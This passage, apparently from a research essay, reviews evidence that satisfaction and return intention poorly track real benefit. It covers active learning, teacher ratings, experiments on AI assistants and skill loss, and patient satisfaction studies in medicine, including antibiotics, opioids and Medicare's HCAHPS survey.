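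Skilled teaching may also help. Students in Park and colleagues' active classes rated their instructors as better at running group activities, and this offset part of the drop in felt learning. Without the higher ratings, the estimated gap would have been 11.6 percentage points instead of 9.5.

Even among the medical students, preference did not follow benefit closely. Nearly all the gain in test scores went to students whose first-year grades were in the lower half. Those in the upper half gained 0.05 SD, indistinguishable from zero, yet their feeling of learning rose by 0.48 SD. Students on average preferred the better format, but the upper half liked it nearly as much as the lower half did.

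Elsewhere, learning has improved without any visible change in satisfaction. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, compared two versions of a statistics workshop. Students who took part in an experiment and analysed their own data scored 3.72 out of 5 on a quiz, while those who heard the experiment described and analysed ready-made data scored 3.43. Satisfaction was 6.68 out of 10 in the first group and 7.00 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with only 39 students, the study could have missed a real difference in satisfaction in either direction.

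### Ratings of teachers and later results

University students' ratings of their teachers are one of the oldest large-scale uses of satisfaction as a proxy for benefit. The proxy is hard to test when students choose their teachers, because a popular teacher may attract more able students. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) avoided this problem by studying the US Air Force Academy, which had assigned students to professors at random. The students also had to take follow-on courses, so the study could measure how well each professor had prepared them.

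Students of higher-rated professors did better in the current course, but the ratings poorly predicted how those students did later. In mathematics, students whose professors got good results in the first course did significantly worse in related courses afterwards. According to *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, professors who excel at raising current achievement teach in ways that improve their ratings but harm their students' later work, possibly because they concentrate on what will be on the first exam at the expense of the understanding students need for later courses.

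Orzel's *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated* describes the effect as a small negative correlation in data on more than 10,000 students. It is still a reason for caution about replacing satisfaction with a quick test, because the first exam result at the academy was itself a poor guide to later learning.

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) found a similar result at Bocconi University in Milan, which also assigned students to teachers at random. Teachers whose students did better in later courses tended to receive worse ratings. The weather affected the ratings too, which is hard to explain if students were judging only how well they had been taught.

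In a broader review, Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) combined studies that compared sections of the same course under different teachers, and found no significant correlation between ratings and learning. They concluded that earlier reviews had found a positive correlation largely because small studies with striking results had distorted the average.

This evidence also has limits. Teachers of the same course may differ too little for a comparison to reveal much, and a common final exam doesn't measure the later effects that Carrell and West found. Ratings can also be useful without predicting exam results, since students can readily tell whether a teacher was rude, inaudible or regularly late.

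### What narrows the gap

Repeated experience helps some learners choose better. In Onan (2022), the share of students who chose mixed practice rose from 13% to 40% as they gained experience with it, though most still preferred blocked practice at the end. A prompt intended to improve their choices made no difference. A user who leaves after one difficult session doesn't get that repeated experience.

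Telling people about the problem has mixed results. Near the start of another physics course, a Harvard instructor gave a 20-minute talk on active learning and on how misleading the feeling of learning can be. At the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their opinion of active learning had improved, and 75% said the talk had helped them feel more favorably about it. But Deslauriers and colleagues report no comparison group, so some students might have changed their minds without the talk.

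A brief explanation had less effect in Macaluso and colleagues' experiments. After choosing a schedule, students read that 90% of people learn better when examples are mixed. About half did not answer when asked whether they would now change their choice. Among students who had chosen blocks, more than 60% said they would not switch, and between a fifth and a quarter said they would.

Showing people their own results is more persuasive in principle, because they can't object that the average doesn't apply to them. Janssen, van Gog and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Mental Effort in Students' Perceptions*, tried this with 150 students who learned painters' styles in blocked and mixed order. After the test, half of them saw a chart of their effort, how much they thought they had learned and their actual scores. These students became more willing to use mixed study, but still rated their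 willingness lower than for blocked study (5.04 versus 6.24). Even the 42 students whose charts showed that they had learned more from mixed study did not clearly prefer it.

In a second experiment, 299 students each used only one of the two schedules. Those who studied in mixed order still felt they were learning less, but the effort they reported had no clear link to their willingness to use the method again. Effort may matter most when people can compare a hard method directly with an easy one. Users in an A/B test normally see only one version, so a demanding assistant might be at less of a disadvantage there than in a side-by-side comparison. But anyone who has used an easier assistant elsewhere can still make the comparison.

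### Difficulties that teach nothing

However, people don't always learn more when they struggle. Poor delivery can make a lesson less pleasant without improving it. Deslauriers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students watched a short video of a lecturer who avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. These students expected to remember less than students who watched a fluent lecturer, but both groups remembered the same amount.

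Mixing and self-testing usually help, but not always. Macaluso and colleagues note that mixing works best when categories differ in subtle ways, as bird families do, and that results for mathematical concepts and artificial objects have been inconsistent. Mixing draws attention to the differences between neighbouring examples, which helps little when those differences are already obvious. Study 3 suggests that self-testing may not help when people get too many answers wrong and never see the right ones.

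A company therefore cannot treat low return intention as a sign of good teaching. If Lena's assistant gives her hints she cannot follow and never shows her a solution, she will spend three hours on her homework, learn very little, and be right to give the assistant two stars.

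## AI help with study and work: felt gains and measured gains

Students still do some of the work when they reread a text or listen to a lecture, but an AI assistant can do all of it, as Lena's did when it solved her ten problems. If the findings from learning research apply to AI assistants, people who get this kind of help should do better while they have it, do worse afterwards, and not notice that they have learned less. Experiments with AI assistants mostly support the first two predictions, but the evidence on the third is more mixed.

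### Scores with the assistant and without it

The experiment closest to Lena's story, reported by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Some mathematics classes used a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Others used a tutor built on the same model and given the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but never the full answer. The rest practised with textbooks and notes. Everyone then took an exam without help.

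Other researchers have used the same basic design with adults. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three trials in which people solved fraction or reading problems with GPT-5's help, then solved the last few without it. The sessions took 10 to 15 minutes. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, had people judge whether news items were real, discuss them with a chatbot, and then judge new items alone, in three sessions over four weeks. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied programmers learning to use Trio, a Python library new to all of them.

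| Experiment | People | With the assistant | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Nearly 1,000 pupils in the whole trial | Practice scores 48% above the textbook group | Exam scores 17% below the textbook group |
| Bastani and colleagues, hint-giving tutor | Same trial | Practice scores 127% above the textbook group | No detectable difference |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, first trial | 1,222 people in the three trials | Better than people working alone | Solved 57% of problems, against 74% for people who never had help |
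| Liu and colleagues, fractions, second trial | As above | As above | 71% against 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | As above | As above | 76% against 89% |
| Rani and colleagues | 67 adults in the US and UK | 21 percentage points more accurate than before the chat | 15 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0 |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | No reliable gain in speed | Quiz scores 0.74 SD below programmers who had no AI |

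The Turkish study's 17% reduction in exam scores sounds larger than it was. The textbook group averaged only 32%, so the reduction was about 5 percentage points, or 0.2 SD.

Much of that loss probably came from missed practice. Pupils with the plain chatbot mostly pasted in the question or asked for the answer. Bastani and colleagues asked the chatbot "What is the answer?", the pupils' most common request, ten times for each practice problem, and it was right only 51% of the time. There was no sign that pupils did worst on the exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong, as they should have if its faulty reasoning had misled them. They seem to have copied the answers without taking in the reasoning.

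People who copy the assistant's answers get less practice than people who work alone, so a lower score afterwards doesn't mean that the assistant took away an ability. Liu and colleagues argue that the assistant also made people less willing to try. In the reading trial, people who had just lost access to GPT-5 skipped 8% of the test problems, compared with 1% for those who had worked alone. One proposed explanation is that fast answers make unaided work feel slow. Another is that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do.

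Participants took these tests minutes after losing the assistant, so the results may partly reflect annoyance at losing it. The researchers tried to allow for this in the reading trial by giving the other group a sidebar of test-taking tips and then removing it too, but losing the tips would annoy few people as much as losing GPT-5.

The false-news study is weaker evidence of lost skill, because it had no group that did the same tasks without AI. People's accuracy at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, a drop that could be due to chance. The clear decline was in the judgements they made straight after the chat, when they may have been tired, and almost all of it was in spotting fakes. The 21-point gain during the chats is also inflated, because the researchers had removed the news items that the chatbot got wrong.

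People who left more of the thinking to the assistant generally did worse without it. In the second fractions trial, those who asked GPT-5 for answers did worse on the test than everyone else and worse than on their own pretest. Seven of Shen and Tamkin's programmers asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors. They averaged 65% on the quiz and took 22 minutes on the tasks. Four who had the assistant write all the code averaged 39% and took 19.5 minutes. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for more help when it was easier to get, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. In all three cases people chose how much help to take, so those who were struggling may have asked for more.

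### What users thought they had learned

Pupils who used the plain chatbot did worse on the exam than the textbook group, but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those with the hint-giving tutor did about as well as the textbook group but thought they had done better. Like the physics students, both groups mistakenly judged their learning by how well the lesson went.

The programmers judged their own learning more accurately, as those who worked without AI rated it higher and had learned more. Both groups said they enjoyed the task. But the programmers gave these ratings after the quiz had shown them what they didn't know, and people using an assistant at work seldom get a quiz. Participants also knew beforehand that there would be one, according to Anthropic, which develops Claude and employs Tamkin.

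In the false-news study, 18 of the 67 participants began as skeptics and ended up trusting the chatbot. Many of them said it had taught them to spot false stories. Rani and colleagues treat these 18 as having felt they were improving while they got worse. However, the decline is an average over all 67 participants, and these 18 may not have shared it.

Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading documentation and debugging, yet AI had become the first place they went for help. Interviewees in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) most often reported a stronger sense of agency, meaning they felt more able to shape their lives according to their own goals. One described using AI to compare his personality profile with an interviewer's and plan the conversation. These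 gains may be real while people have the tool, but the study recorded their perceptions and did not test what they could do with or without AI.

### Whether they wanted it again

None of the studies so far included the standard return question. The programmers and the false-news participants reported only what they thought they had gained, and Liu and colleagues report no measure of whether people wanted GPT-5 back. The Turkish trial came closest, because researchers asked pupils how much exam time they would give up to have access to the resources they had practised with. Pupils with the plain chatbot would give up about 2.5 minutes more of a 30-minute exam than the textbook group (2.2 in the paper's own table), and pupils with the hint-giving tutor would give up 3.7 minutes more.

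By this measure, pupils valued the hint-giving tutor most, then the plain chatbot, then the textbooks. If the school had relied on this ranking, it would have chosen the tutor over the plain chatbot, which did more harm. But it would also have chosen the plain chatbot over textbooks, which would have lowered exam scores.

Unlike Lena, these pupils did not prefer the version that gave answers. One likely reason is that the plain chatbot's answers were wrong half the time. Practice counted towards grades, and pupils earned far more marks by using the tutor's hints than by copying the chatbot. Current models rarely get school mathematics wrong, so a plain chatbot might now do better than the tutor in that comparison, though this trial can't show whether it would.

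In a chess experiment, people used an assistant more while liking it less. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes how more than 200 students trained for three months with software that gave them automatic tips. Some could also ask for help whenever they wanted, including the best next move. They asked sparingly at first, but by the end they asked for the best move every three to four moves. Their play improved by 30%, compared with 64% for students who got only the automatic tips, and a gap remained weeks after training ended.

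The students told interviewers that overusing the help would hurt their learning, and many enjoyed the training less because of it. One said, "I want to think for myself, not use the button." But usage figures would have shown the help button becoming more popular every month. The students' repeated use of the button fails the condition that returning should fit aims people would endorse on reflection. Everyone in the experiment had some AI help, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the button was worse than no AI.

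Shen and Tamkin found a similar attraction to AI by accident. In their first pilot study, 35% of participants told to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did.

### Time people thought they had saved

Speed should be easier to judge than learning, since people can time it. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The efficiency-gain illusion* with 24 short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, naming five Olympic medalists or writing a thank-you note. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without an AI chatbot. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,001 people to do the tasks with or without the chatbot.

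People expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5, a saving that could be due to chance. They predicted their unaided times accurately (99 seconds against an actual 93.7) but expected tasks with the chatbot to take half as long as they did (43.3 seconds against 86.2). They seem to have overlooked the time spent writing prompts, which averaged 48.7 seconds, more than half the total. On the easier tasks, using the chatbot took 10 seconds longer than working alone.

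Using the chatbot did reduce effort, from 2.36 to 1.74 on a seven-point scale, though by less than people had predicted. Someone who uses AI to save effort rather than time may therefore be getting what they want.

Another of the paper's studies measured whether people returned to AI, though only over a few minutes. It randomly assigned 592 people to start with two tasks using AI, two tasks alone, or no tasks. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. People who had started with no tasks chose AI about as often as those who had started alone, so the difference came from having used AI.

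Starting with AI also made people less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although those who chose AI took about 7 seconds longer. The rise of 17 percentage points in the share of returning users may have been inertia, since people had just got used to the chat window, and it might have faded by the next day. A product team would normally conclude from such a rise that the product had helped its users.

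In the same paper, one group said they would use AI for 33% of the tasks, while another group, given the choice, used it for 47%. This is the reverse of the usual intention–behaviour gap, in which people do less than they say they will. Stated intention may understate how much people use a tool this easy to open.

Experienced programmers have also misjudged AI's effect on longer tasks. In 2025 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 open-source developers, who did 246 tasks on software they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After working both with and without it, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but Yu and colleagues note that they had taken 19% longer with AI.

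Many developers in METR's later study, which used newer tools, kept certain tasks out of the study because they were unwilling to do them without AI. That unwillingness is itself evidence about return. The excluded tasks were probably the ones where AI would have helped most, so the estimate of time saved was too low. METR concluded in early 2026 that developers were probably working faster with AI by then, but that the data were too biased to show by how much. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, though it is still good evidence that developers can wrongly believe AI saved them time.

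### Tutors that people learn from and like

A well-designed AI tutor can be popular and also improve learning. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared an AI tutor with active physics classes at Harvard. Each of 194 students had one lesson with the tutor at home and another in class. The tutor took students through instructor-written solutions one step at a time. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time, and reported feeling more engaged and more motivated. If asked which method they would return to, they would probably have chosen the tutor, which was also the one they learned more from. However, students took the test right after each lesson, and the experiment covered only two lessons.

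The tutor still made students think, but it let them go at their own pace and correct mistakes as they arose. This deals with the earlier Harvard students' worry about uncorrected mistakes.

Other trials support the finding about learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised mathematics with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's hints and by 1.85% with no help, and the difference in gains between ChatGPT's hints and the tutors' hints could have been due to chance. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that an AI mentoring scheme helped disadvantaged students manage their own studying. The scheme did not allow the AI to give answers and had it ask students about their strategy instead.

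The Turkish tutor withheld answers, but its pupils did no better on the exam than those with textbooks, so withholding answers is not enough to produce a gain. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said they had tested a single tool with fairly simple instructions (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). A more capable model may not be enough either. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* combined the results of many studies and found no reliable difference between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, although both are now old.

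Good teaching can still seem ineffective at the time. In the false-news study, chats in which the AI asked guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy on fake items during the chat and higher accuracy afterwards. This was one of 21 conversational strategies the researchers examined, so the result could easily be due to chance. If the effect is real, a developer who tuned the chatbot for accuracy during the chat would remove the questions that helped people later.

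### When the tool will always be there

An obvious objection to the unaided tests is that people will seldom have to work unaided. If the assistant will always be available, what matters is how well people do while using it. By that standard, the Turkish pupils' 48% improvement is the result that matters, the exam was artificial, and the pupils were right to want the chatbot.

Bastani and colleagues accept that calculators reduced the need for arithmetic and that typing reduced the need for handwriting. But they argue that AI covers far more of what educated people do, and that it makes mistakes its users have to catch. The second point has lost much of its force for school mathematics as models have improved, but the first is harder to dismiss. Liu and colleagues point out that a child who never masters fractions will struggle to learn algebra, even if a machine can do every fraction problem.

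Among programmers, the dispute is about which skills still matter. The survey in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) suggests that engineers may no longer need to learn new languages and libraries so thoroughly. It also suggests that reading code is becoming less relevant because programmers trust AI-written code more, but the fact that they read less code doesn't show that they can safely do so. Shen and Tamkin agree that remembering syntax will matter less, but argue that people who supervise AI must be able to read code, understand its design and find its faults. The AI group in their experiment fell furthest behind on the questions about finding faults.

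The reply holds best for tasks where the assistant will always be available, mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot, and the person doesn't need the skill to learn anything else. Examples include recalling the exact syntax of a library function, converting units, and formatting a list of references. Someone who returns to an assistant for these tasks has probably benefited, even if they could no longer do them alone.

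It fails for a pupil learning fractions, and for a programmer who has to approve code that runs a hospital's equipment. It also fails, less obviously, for false news. A chatbot can check a headline only if the reader asks, and readers ask only about headlines they already suspect. In the false-news study, people became worse at noticing fakes, which they would need to do to know when to open the app.

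For Lena, the answer depends on what she studies next. Copying the solutions lost her ten marks and little else if she goes on to study history, but she will need the calculus she skipped if she goes on to study engineering.

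## Patient satisfaction and health outcomes

Much medical care is a credence good, meaning that patients often cannot judge its quality even after receiving it, yet medicine has long rewarded patient satisfaction. Medicare, the US government's health insurance program for older people, has tied part of hospitals' pay to patients' survey answers since October 2012. Researchers can compare those answers with hospital records and death certificates, and few other industries keep such good records of what happened to their customers.

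### Satisfaction and the risk of death

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults who had visited a doctor or clinic in the past year. The survey followed each person for two years between 2000 and 2007, so the researchers could compare satisfaction in the first year with health care use in the second. They also searched death records up to the end of 2006 for 36,428 of these people, with an average follow-up of 3.9 years.

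The satisfaction score averaged five answers. Four were about how often doctors and other staff had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with the patient. The fifth was a rating, from 0 to 10, of all the patient's health care. The researchers split people into four groups by score and adjusted for age, income, insurance, smoking, illnesses, self-rated health and first-year use of health care.

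| Outcome | Most satisfied group compared with the least satisfied | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of an emergency department visit | 8% lower | 16% lower to no difference |
| Odds of a hospital admission | 12% higher | 2% to 23% higher |
| Total health spending | 8.8% higher | 1.6% to 16.6% higher |
| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher | 2.3% to 16.4% higher |
| Risk of death | 26% higher | 5% to 53% higher |

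During the study, 1,396 people (3.8%) died. At that rate, a 26% higher risk would mean about one extra death per 100 people over nearly four years.

Fenton and colleagues suggest that satisfied patients may get more discretionary care, meaning tests, drugs and procedures that bring little benefit but can do harm. Patients often ask for such care, doctors often agree, and patients are more satisfied when doctors agree. The paper cites earlier research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for acute low back pain.

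Very ill patients may get more attention from their doctors, rate them highly and die sooner for reasons unrelated to their care. To check whether this explained the difference in risk, the researchers left out people who rated their health as poor and people with three or more chronic diseases. The difference grew to 44%. The most satisfied patients also reported better health on average. Hung, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction*, found the same in later data from the same survey. The odds of high satisfaction were about six times as high for people in excellent health as for people in fair or poor health.

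The illnesses the survey recorded therefore don't explain the result, but others might. The list of eight chronic diseases did not include cancer, for example, and a patient newly diagnosed with cancer may see many attentive doctors.

The pattern of deaths is also odd, because only the most satisfied group had a clearly higher risk. The risk in the two middle groups was within 8% of that in the least satisfied group, a difference that chance could explain. If satisfying patients caused deaths, the risk should probably rise more steadily with satisfaction. Brenda Sirovich, in a commentary quoted in *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, noted that the excess in deaths was far larger than the excess in hospital admissions. This is hard to explain if extra care caused the deaths.

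Fenton and colleagues also measured satisfaction in only one year and did not assign it at random. Trinh, Fortier and Kain (2019) argue in *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* that randomly assigning patients to a "dissatisfied" group would be unethical. The Fenton study gives good reason not to assume that satisfied patients are doing well, but weak evidence that satisfying patients shortens their lives.

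### Hospitals that patients rate highly

Most other research links positive patient reports with better care. Doyle and colleagues (2013), in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience*, reviewed 55 studies covering safety and how well treatment worked. They found 429 positive associations, 127 cases with no association, and few negative associations. For health outcomes measured by someone other than the patient, they found 29 positive associations and 11 cases with no association.

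Patient experience is a little different from satisfaction. *Let Us Take It into Our Own Hands* describes experience as what happened from the patient's point of view, while satisfaction probably reflects what the patient expected. Good communication may improve health by helping patients follow their treatment. In one analysis that Doyle and colleagues included, patients had 1.62 times the odds of following medical advice when their doctors had been trained in communication.

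Doyle and colleagues acknowledge that counting associations gives a tiny one as much weight as a large one, and that journals may prefer to publish positive results. They also found mixed evidence on whether patients can judge technical quality. In one study, medical reviewers classified only 2% of patient-reported errors as real clinical errors and attributed most of the rest to misunderstandings or poor communication. A newer review of 30 studies, described in Picker's *New systematic review explores link between patient experience and patient safety*, also found positive links between patient experience and safety, but not in every study.

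*Relationship Between Patient Satisfaction With Inpatient Care and Hospital Readmission* (Boulding and colleagues, 2011) compared up to 2,562 US hospitals. Its measure of overall satisfaction combined patients' rating of the hospital with their willingness to recommend it to friends and family. The study also used two questions about discharge: whether staff had discussed the help patients would have at home, and whether patients had received written information about symptoms to watch for.

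About 20% of patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia returned to hospital within 30 days. Hospitals at the 75th percentile for satisfaction had 2.3% to 3.1% fewer readmissions than hospitals at the 25th percentile, depending on the illness. The difference is only about half a percentage point, but satisfaction predicted readmissions better than how closely hospitals followed clinical guidelines did.

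Patients received the survey between two days and six weeks after leaving the hospital, so some had already been readmitted and may have given lower ratings because of it. A smaller study avoided this problem by surveying 846 patients before they knew whether they would be readmitted within a month. According to MDLinx's *High patient satisfaction and better communication may reduce hospital readmissions*, patients who were "very satisfied" with their care were 39% less likely to be readmitted than those who were less satisfied.

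### How both findings can be true

The difference between questions about communication and overall ratings does not explain why satisfaction predicted good outcomes in some studies and bad ones in others. Four of the five questions in Fenton and colleagues' score concerned communication, and the overall ratings in Boulding and colleagues' study predicted readmissions at least as consistently as the questions about discharge did.

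Boulding and colleagues compared hospitals, while Fenton and colleagues compared individual patients. A hospital's score averages the answers of many patients, which evens out much of the difference between easily pleased and critical patients, so the score better reflects what staff do for everyone. Hospitals' overall scores were most closely related to how well nurses communicated, and much less to cleanliness or noise. Individual patients' scores also depend on their temperament, their expectations and whether their doctors agreed to their requests.

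Patients also vary in how much they influence their treatment. Someone with a sore back can ask a family doctor for a scan, while someone having a heart attack seldom directs their own care. Overall ratings can reflect both good care and granted requests, and granted requests probably affect ratings more where patients make more requests.

Patients' feelings about their care are less likely to affect their answers to questions about specific events. A patient who doesn't know whether the surgeon chose the right operation still knows whether a nurse handed over a list of warning signs. Whether a doctor "listened carefully" is less clear-cut, because a patient whose doctor listened to every word and then refused a scan may still feel ignored.

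### Antibiotics for colds

The effect of granting requests is clearer for colds, because viruses cause nearly all of them and antibiotics don't work on viruses. Kathryn Martinez and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic studied 8,437 visits for respiratory infections to 85 doctors on an American telemedicine service between 2013 and 2016. About two-thirds of patients received antibiotics. Healthcare Dive reports that 91% of those patients gave the top rating, compared with 86% of patients who received another medicine and 72% of those who received no prescription.

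In Advisory Board's *Give me antibiotics—or else* (2018), the researchers say that no other patient or doctor factor was as strongly associated with satisfaction as an antibiotic prescription. Doctors in the top quarter for satisfaction prescribed antibiotics at least half the time, according to Healthcare Dive. In a related study, prescribing also saved about 20 seconds per appointment, so a doctor with patients waiting and a public rating had two reasons to prescribe.

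Some of these infections were bacterial, and those patients had good reason to be pleased with an antibiotic. But most of the difference in ratings came from getting any medicine at all. Compared with no prescription, ratings were 19 percentage points higher for an antibiotic and 14 points higher for another kind of medicine.

Ratings can stay high when doctors prescribe fewer antibiotics. Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, studied 47,695 rated visits to a service that trains its clinicians to explain why a patient doesn't need antibiotics. All the visits were for upper respiratory infections or bronchitis, with no other condition that would call for an antibiotic. Only 15% of patients received one. Patients gave five stars to 97.7% of visits with an antibiotic, 95.6% with another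 medicine and 92.4% with no prescription.

The difference between an antibiotic and no prescription was therefore 5 points instead of 19, but this is partly because almost everyone gave five stars. An antibiotic still raised the odds of five stars by a factor of about 2.6 after adjustment, and CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study suggests antibiotic stewardship, high provider ratings can coexist* puts the earlier study's figure at more than three. Two-thirds of the one-star ratings came from the 23% of patients who left without a prescription. The two services differed in other ways, so something other than the training may have narrowed the difference.

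In a study of 12,842 telemedicine visits for children, 93.4% of parents gave five stars when the doctor prescribed an antibiotic and 80.8% when the doctor did not. Yet Healio's *Pediatricians less likely than non-pediatricians to prescribe antibiotics via telemedicine* (2019) reports that pediatricians prescribed fewer antibiotics than other doctors and received higher ratings. Their visits were about a minute longer, which may have given them time to explain. A review, *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*, found that patients were less satisfied in practices that prescribed few antibiotics, but that information and reassurance were also associated with high satisfaction.

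Many patients may not care whether they get an antibiotic. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* studied people with coughs in several countries and found that 95% were satisfied with their visit. Antibiotics made a difference to satisfaction only among patients who had hoped for them. Prescribing was much more strongly linked to clinicians' impressions of what patients wanted than to what patients said they hoped for or expected, so some doctors may have been prescribing to please people who would have been just as happy without antibiotics.

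The closest medical evidence on willingness to return comes from trials of delayed prescriptions, which patients fill only if they don't get better. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* covers one such trial by Arroll and colleagues and two by Little and colleagues. Each compared delayed prescriptions with immediate ones and recorded whether patients would consult a doctor again.

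| Trial | Satisfied, delayed | Satisfied, immediate | Would consult again, delayed | Would consult again, immediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arroll and colleagues, colds | 96% | 94% | 73% | 65% |
| Little and colleagues, sore throats | 93% | 96% | 57% | 79% |
| Little and colleagues, children's ear infections | 77% | 91% | 63% | 83% |

In the sore throat trial, the two groups were about equally satisfied, but the patients with delayed prescriptions were much less likely to say they would consult again. They were also less likely to believe that antibiotics worked (60% against 87%). Many had presumably learned that a sore throat goes away by itself. A clinic that ranked its doctors by patients' willingness to return would have favored those who prescribed antibiotics immediately, even though this taught patients to seek help they mostly didn't need. The cold trial found no clear difference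 in either measure.

### Paying hospitals for patients' answers

Medicare collects feedback from recently discharged hospital patients through the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems survey, or HCAHPS. Hospitals have used it nationally since 2006, and Medicare has published the results since 2008. Patients answer questions about communication with nurses and doctors, the explanation of medicines, and the information they took home. They also rate the hospital from 0 to 10 and say whether they would recommend it.

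Goodrich and Lazenby (2022), in *Elements of patient satisfaction*, trace the question of whether patients would recommend a hospital to Reichheld's work on customer loyalty. They object that using it in hospitals treats loyalty as if it were satisfaction, and that nurses are held responsible for a score that also reflects marketing and the building. Medicare publishes the answers to this question, but its payment formula uses patients' 0-to-10 rating of the hospital.

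Medicare withholds 2% of participating hospitals' basic payments for inpatient stays, then redistributes the money based on their performance. Trinh and colleagues report that patient experience made up 25% of the performance score in 2018, alongside safety, clinical care and cost, and its share was the same for payments in the 2026 fiscal year. Roughly 0.5% of a hospital's basic payments therefore depends on the patient experience survey, or $500,000 for a hospital that receives $100 million. The other 75% of the score limits what a hospital can gain by pleasing patients at the expense of their health.

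Scores have risen in every category since Medicare began publishing them. Trinh and colleagues say it is unclear whether patients are more satisfied or hospitals have become better at managing care with the survey's questions in mind. Managing care this way can still help patients, for example if a hospital starts giving every patient written instructions because the survey includes a question about them. It is worse if nurses learn to repeat the survey's wording at the bedside so that patients will remember it.

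### Opioids and the pain questions

The HCAHPS survey originally included questions about how often staff had controlled patients' pain well and how often they had done everything they could to help with it. Doctors and hospitals feared that these questions rewarded prescribing opioids, since giving a patient a strong painkiller is the quickest way to get a good answer. Trinh and colleagues argue that well-meant efforts to relieve pain after surgery contributed to overprescribing, addiction and overdose deaths.

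Medicare removed the pain questions from its payment formula starting with the 2018 fiscal year. It said it knew of no studies linking the questions to prescribing, but wanted to remove any pressure that doctors might feel. In January 2018 it replaced the questions with new ones about how often staff had talked with patients about their pain and how to treat it. It dropped those too in October 2019, after Congress passed a law on the opioid crisis.

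Later research does not settle whether the fear was justified. *Prescription Opioid Use and Satisfaction With Care Among Adults With Musculoskeletal Conditions* (Sites and colleagues, 2018) used the same national survey as Fenton and colleagues. People who took opioids regularly were more likely to be highly satisfied with their care, even though they had more pain and worse health. But Lee and colleagues (2017) compared 47 hospitals in Michigan and found no correlation between the amount of opioids prescribed after surgery and patients' answers to the HCAHPS pain questions. Schwartz and colleagues (2014) also found no link between satisfaction and painkillers in emergency departments.

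The difference may arise because people who take opioids for years can leave a doctor who refuses to prescribe them, so those still taking them have often found a doctor who agrees. Surgical patients stay in one hospital for a few days and may care more about whether the staff took their pain seriously. If so, the original questions did less harm in hospitals than doctors feared, and removing them gave hospitals less reason to notice patients in pain.

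### Patients who go to better hospitals

Patients can choose better hospitals even when they can't judge the treatment themselves. Chandra, Finkelstein, Sacarny and Syverson (2016), in *Health Care Exceptionalism?*, studied Medicare patients with conditions such as heart attacks and pneumonia. Hospitals with better results, including higher survival rates, treated a larger share of patients and grew faster. The link was stronger among patients who had more choice of hospital, which suggests that their choices were part of the reason.

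Few people have had enough heart attacks to compare hospitals from experience, so patients must be relying on referring doctors, friends or a hospital's reputation. People deciding whether to return to an AI assistant, by contrast, usually have no equivalent of a referring doctor.

Whether patients leave early can also indicate the quality of their care. Italian patients can sign a form and leave hospital against medical advice, and Grillo Ruggieri, Berta and colleagues (2018), in *Patient satisfaction, patients leaving hospital against medical advice and mortality*, found that more did so where satisfaction was lower. Higher rates of leaving were associated with higher death rates across 229 surgical wards, but there was no clear link across 176 medical wards, such as cardiology and neurology. Patients who leave against advice take some risk, so their leaving is probably stronger evidence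 about their care than an unopened app is about an assistant.

### Better questions about an assistant

The hospital evidence favors asking users about events they could observe. After a conversation about a rash, a company could ask whether the assistant said which symptoms should send the user to a doctor, or whether it asked what medicines the user was taking. The user can answer both questions without medical knowledge. Companies can also check the answers against the conversation, whereas a hospital usually has no transcript of what a nurse said.

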